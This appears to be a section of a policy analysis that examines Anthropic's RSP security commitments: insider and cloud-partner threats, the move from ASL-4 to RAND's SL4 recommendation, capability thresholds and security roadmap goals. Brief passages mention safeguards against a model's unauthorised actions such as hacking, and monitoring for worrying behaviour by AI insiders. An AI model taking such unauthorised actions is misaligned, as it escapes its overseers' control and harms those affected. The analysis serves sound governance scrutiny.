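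A measure marked "not disclosed" may still be in place, since a company has good reason not to tell attackers exactly how it defends itself. Anthropic (2026) records in its history of the policy that in October 2024 it planned a structured insider threat programme and research tools that give no direct access to the weights. If it has carried out those plans, it is closer to SL3 than the table suggests, especially on interfaces.

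However, Anthropic's list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some of the controls did not apply everywhere in May 2025. How much that matters depends on where the exceptions were.

### The missing list of measures

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures after RAND's report came out. In late 2024, months after the report's release, a participant in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the list had never appeared and that version 2.0 had dropped various of version 1.0's specific measures.

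Anthropic came closest to replying in the plans it published alongside version 2.0. They cover 17 areas of security, from staff clearance levels to fake model weights meant to expose intruders. Anthropic called the descriptions "non-binding". The activation report later confirmed some of the planned measures, but it too describes only a selection.

The same participant later withdrew part of the criticism, reasoning that nobody knows in advance which measures will work best, so committing to particular ones could waste effort. Another participant thought version 2.0 was clearer than its predecessor on the most important point, which attackers the company has to stop.

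This is a reasonable defence of setting goals instead of listing measures, but it makes the goals more important. If a company doesn't commit to particular measures, outsiders can hold it to little besides its list of the attackers it says it will defend against. Anthropic shortened that list seven months after version 2.0.

### The timing of the insider change

Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. Critics suspected that Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard and that the company had lowered the standard in time for the launch of Opus 4.

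The dates fit that suspicion but do not prove it. Anthropic may have met the old standard and decided that it was too burdensome to maintain. It may also have relied on temporary measures, which the RSP allowed if they gave the same assurance. Anthropic has not shown which of these happened, and outsiders cannot tell without knowing the state of its insider controls in early May 2025.

Anthropic's justification was that theft contributes little to either of the dangers that trigger ASL-3. It argued that amateurs seeking CBRN weapons are unlikely to get help from stolen weights, and that the risk from a model that can replace an entry-level researcher does not depend on theft.

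The first half of that argument is hard to reconcile with the activation report from the same month, in which Anthropic warned that theft could give malicious actors the "persistent and unfettered access" that its CBRN threat model involves. The thief and the eventual user may also be different people, since someone who steals a model for its commercial value could sell or leak it, and amateurs could then use it.

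The second half is harder to defend. ASL-3 security has to be adequate for every model up to the threshold for the next level, which for AI research was a dramatic acceleration of progress. A model just below that threshold would be a very attractive target, and the employees whom the standard isn't meant to stop would be best placed to steal it. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic did say that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

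### Staff at the cloud providers

People outside Anthropic might also get close to the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an article that appeared after the change, argues that the corporate espionage teams ASL-3 must protect against include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest cloud companies in the world.

A reply from Anthropic's side said that version 2.2 had put this threat out of scope. The article's author disagreed, because corporate espionage teams are still on the list. The author has a strong case based on the text alone, since the footnote qualifies only the words "internal employees". It is less clear whether a cloud partner's staff count as insiders, because the footnote defines insiders by their access to systems that process weights and does not mention who employs them.

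Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have insider protections, approval controls for access, and audit logs. These would help against a single dishonest employee at a partner, but much less if the partner itself tried to steal the weights, because the partner runs the controls. RAND's SL3 has a similar weakness because it also relies on suppliers to keep themselves secure.

### Who checks

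Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company met ASL-3. They shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. Anthropic also committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed the policy's procedures.

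Third parties audited the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, suggested important improvements, which the company did not disclose. Anthropic also holds several general certificates, including ISO 27001 for managing information security. Such certificates show that a company runs an organised security programme, but they do not establish whether a crime syndicate or a researcher could steal the weights. A design audit does not establish this either, because well-designed controls can still have exceptions in practice.

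Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, somewhat strengthened outside review. It allows the Trust to request external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are regular assessments of its models' risks and safeguards. The Trust can also approve or reject the company's choice of reviewers.

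## How the ASL-4 goal became a recommendation of SL4

Since October 2024, Anthropic has not designed ASL-3 to stop a state that deliberately targets the company. It left that task to a stronger tier, the ASL-4 Security Standard, which it never specified in detail. In February 2026 it replaced ASL-4 with RAND's SL4, which is much more specific. The ASL-4 goal was binding on Anthropic, but SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

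### What ASL-4 had to achieve

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic only guessed at which models would need ASL-4. Its suggestions included a model that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and one whose weights would greatly help a malicious AI programme. Anthropic promised to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below.

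Anthropic dropped that promise in version 2.1 (March 2025), reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Less than two months later it activated ASL-3, which would have been the deadline for the ASL-4 tests under the old promise.

Version 2.1 named two capabilities that would need more than ASL-3: substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme develop CBRN weapons, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. For the second, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made ASL-4 security the minimum, and Anthropic expected that even stronger protection might be necessary.

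Anthropic described ASL-4 security as protection against state-level adversaries stealing model weights. That could mean protection against capable states' standard operations (OC4) or their top-priority operations (OC5), and Anthropic never published a list of measures that would clarify which it meant.

ASL-4 was vague, but a model past one of these thresholds would still have had to wait for stronger security, because Anthropic called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. However, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk.

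### The two columns of version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for protections it already has, so it has kept ASL-3 and dropped ASL-4. The policy includes SL4 only in its recommendations for all frontier developers, for two capabilities. The table follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, which keeps Version 3.0's wording on SL4.

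| | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model can replace the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit from | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Anthropic's own plan | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers | Complete "moonshot" security research, monitor all critical AI development, assess and test its models and safeguards, publish externally reviewed Risk Reports |
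| Recommendation for all frontier developers | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes such harm significantly more likely | The same argument, extended to users backed by top-tier states, plus controls on every insider up to the chief executive |
| Security this would likely mean | "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |

For novel weapons, Anthropic's own plan doesn't require better weight security. It extends existing protections to more uses of the model, so Anthropic could complete the plan and still aim only for the ASL-3 goal, which lies between SL2 and SL3. For automated research, the plan includes work on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic commits to completing research projects rather than reaching a particular level of security.

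The recommendation on insiders is also far stricter than ASL-3. It covers malicious employees with the highest level of access, whom ASL-3 leaves out.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary.

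"Highly capable" here means past the automated-research threshold, so neither promise applies to a model that has passed only the weapons threshold. The promises also don't apply in a close race where one competitor has weak safeguards, which seems a likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

### Does the argument support the change?

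The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. In its announcement, Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also said it often could not tell whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, which weakened its case that others should act.

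Anthropic then argued that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible to put in place without outside help. As an example, it quoted RAND's statements that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". Anthropic could have kept ASL-4 and ASL-5 by defining them so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

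The quotation is accurate, and Anthropic makes clear that it concerns SL5. But Anthropic now recommends SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. In its announcement, Anthropic could have argued against promising that level because AI chips in 2024 could not meet SL4's requirement for confidential computing that resists physical attack. Instead, it relied too heavily on the difficulty of SL5.

The collective action problem is also a better argument against pausing than against protecting weights. A company that pauses may fall behind, while strict security controls slow its researchers but let them keep working. Good security is useful even when competitors are careless, because a thief who wants the best model has to steal it from whoever has it.

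The argument is stronger if several companies have equally dangerous models. A group that wants a biological weapon needs only one model past the threshold, and it will steal from the company with the weakest security, so Anthropic could spend heavily on SL4 and barely reduce the risk to the world. But a state that wants to speed up its AI research has more reason to try to steal the leading model, so Anthropic's security would matter more.

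Anthropic has recently shown that it will accept some disruption on its own. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its newest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model. The delay was meant to improve safeguards against misuse of the model and against unauthorised actions by it, such as hacking, rather than to prevent theft. A six-week delay is also a small disruption compared with rebuilding data centres. For larger slowdowns, Amodei wants legislation that would let a federal body decide when companies must pause training.

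### An honest retreat or a broken promise

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who contributed to version 3, thinks that committing to specific measures was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. If he is right, a firm promise of SL4 could be a mistake even if every competitor made the same promise.

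The history of ASL-4 gives him some support, since Anthropic went more than two years without working out what the standard should contain. But Anthropic had a third option besides a fixed list of measures and an aspiration. It could have named the attackers it wanted ASL-4 to stop and left the measures open, as it had done for ASL-3.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is cautiously favourable. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It values the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

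Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also credits Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between companies and with governments harder. This is an awkward problem for the policy, because its main justification is that companies need to act together.

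A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3*, an online post about the change, disputes that the commitments were ever conditional. The commenter reports that, in several years of conversations, Anthropic employees said the RSP might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. Version 2.2 mostly supports the commenter. It allowed an exception if a competitor behaved dangerously, but by default Anthropic would meet its own standard whatever others did.

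Mowshowitz is more positive about the security target itself. In a follow-up post on version 3, he welcomes the naming of SL4 and the recommendation to protect against insiders up to the chief executive. The reference to SL4 gives outsiders a published list of measures they can check a company against, which they never had with ASL-4.

### Whether SL4 is high enough

For novel weapons, SL4 looks like a reasonable target. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. Even if such a team spent its whole budget on stealing the weights, it would usually stay within RAND's $10 million budget for an OC4 operation and lack a state's legal cover and infrastructure.

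SL4 seems too low for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that theft would not help users cause a catastrophe, even users backed by top-tier states. But RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by such states, and only SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations, which RAND calls OC5. A model that could replace the whole research staff of a leading AI company would probably be one of the few targets for which a state would mount an OC5 operation. A company could therefore meet SL4 and still be unable to show what Anthropic recommends.

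The word "most" also means that some operations could still succeed. Even if each standard operation had only a 5 per cent chance of success against an SL4 system, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem by saying that developers should match their security to the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and that those under such a regime need not treat each other as threats. If the leading cyber powers joined such a regime, the remaining attackers would be weaker and SL4 might be enough. No such regime binds them yet, so Anthropic's qualification points towards SL5 for automated research.

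There are good practical reasons to recommend SL4 as the next step anyway. Companies might ignore a recommendation that none of them could follow, and because RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, any company aiming for SL5 has to meet SL4 first. Some of RAND's experts also doubted that anything above SL3 would make a difference. But these reasons don't show that SL4 would protect a model capable of automating AI research.

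### Whether any model has reached the thresholds

Anthropic has not declared either threshold crossed, but its models are close enough to both that it is uncertain. The company concluded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models had not reached the automated-research threshold. It said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported.

These models include one that Anthropic has no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but someone can still steal its weights.

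According to Webull, Anthropic now acts as though its models have crossed a threshold for significantly helping people who seek chemical or biological weapons. Under Anthropic's plan, this means extending ASL-3 protections to more uses, but it does not require the company to reach SL4.

Anthropic has also rewritten both thresholds since February 2026. Originally, a model met the weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced expert teams. Since May, it must be able to replace scarce expertise at every step from designing the agent to deploying it. That is harder to reach, although Anthropic lowered the required scale of harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse.

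The automated-research threshold originally applied when a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. It now requires progress twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that developers achieved without much help from AI. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

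Under the July wording, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow research down by as much. Anthropic chose this wording because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. But this makes the threshold a poor guide to how much security the weights need. A model that does an enormous amount of research and only keeps progress steady could be as valuable to a thief as one that accelerates it. The other test, whether models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, measures that value more directly.

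In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. Anthropic's treatment of biological risk fits the second prediction. The rewrites are compatible with the first, but Anthropic may simply have found better definitions.

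In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, even though Anthropic had shared additional non-public material. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the published version in response. The finding is about the quality of the argument and does not mean that the threshold had been crossed.

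### The security goals Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's own plans for better security are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 it promised to start one to three "moonshot" projects by April, aimed at protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the Roadmap, lists seven candidates. Three of them closely match measures in RAND's benchmarks:

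- a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development (SL4)
- a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles (SL3)
- a pilot in which all work with models, including research and training, goes through interfaces instead of raw weights (SL3)

Anthropic chose none of these three as a moonshot, though it may have pursued them elsewhere. The last one suggests that in February 2026 some employees still worked directly with raw weights, which SL3 is meant to prevent.

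By 2 April Anthropic had begun two projects. One was a small mock-up of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical protection, to find out how much productivity would fall. The other was "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs to show which weights produced them. This would help Anthropic notice if an attacker had altered or replaced a model, but would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

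In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock-up from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for more immediate security work. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". Anthropic is trying to build strong security, so this is better evidence of the difficulty than RAND's sentence about SL5.

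By October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" both projects. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them, listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce some of them. It had not focused on physical protection, which was part of the original goal. Its update included no figures for lost productivity. The signing project produced a working prototype and led Anthropic to sign all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless glitch.

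Anthropic also said it would soon run models in isolated environments. This could be a step towards SL4, which requires the weights to be in a physically separate setup, but Anthropic has not said whether the isolation will be physical.

Two broader goals remain. By 1 January 2027 Anthropic wants to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. By 1 July 2027 it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements across the company. In October it added the physical security of data centres to that list because it is building more of its own.

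These dates may be too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A model for which Anthropic recommends SL4 could therefore exist months before the company finishes this round of improvements, and reaching SL4 is not one of the Roadmap's headline goals.
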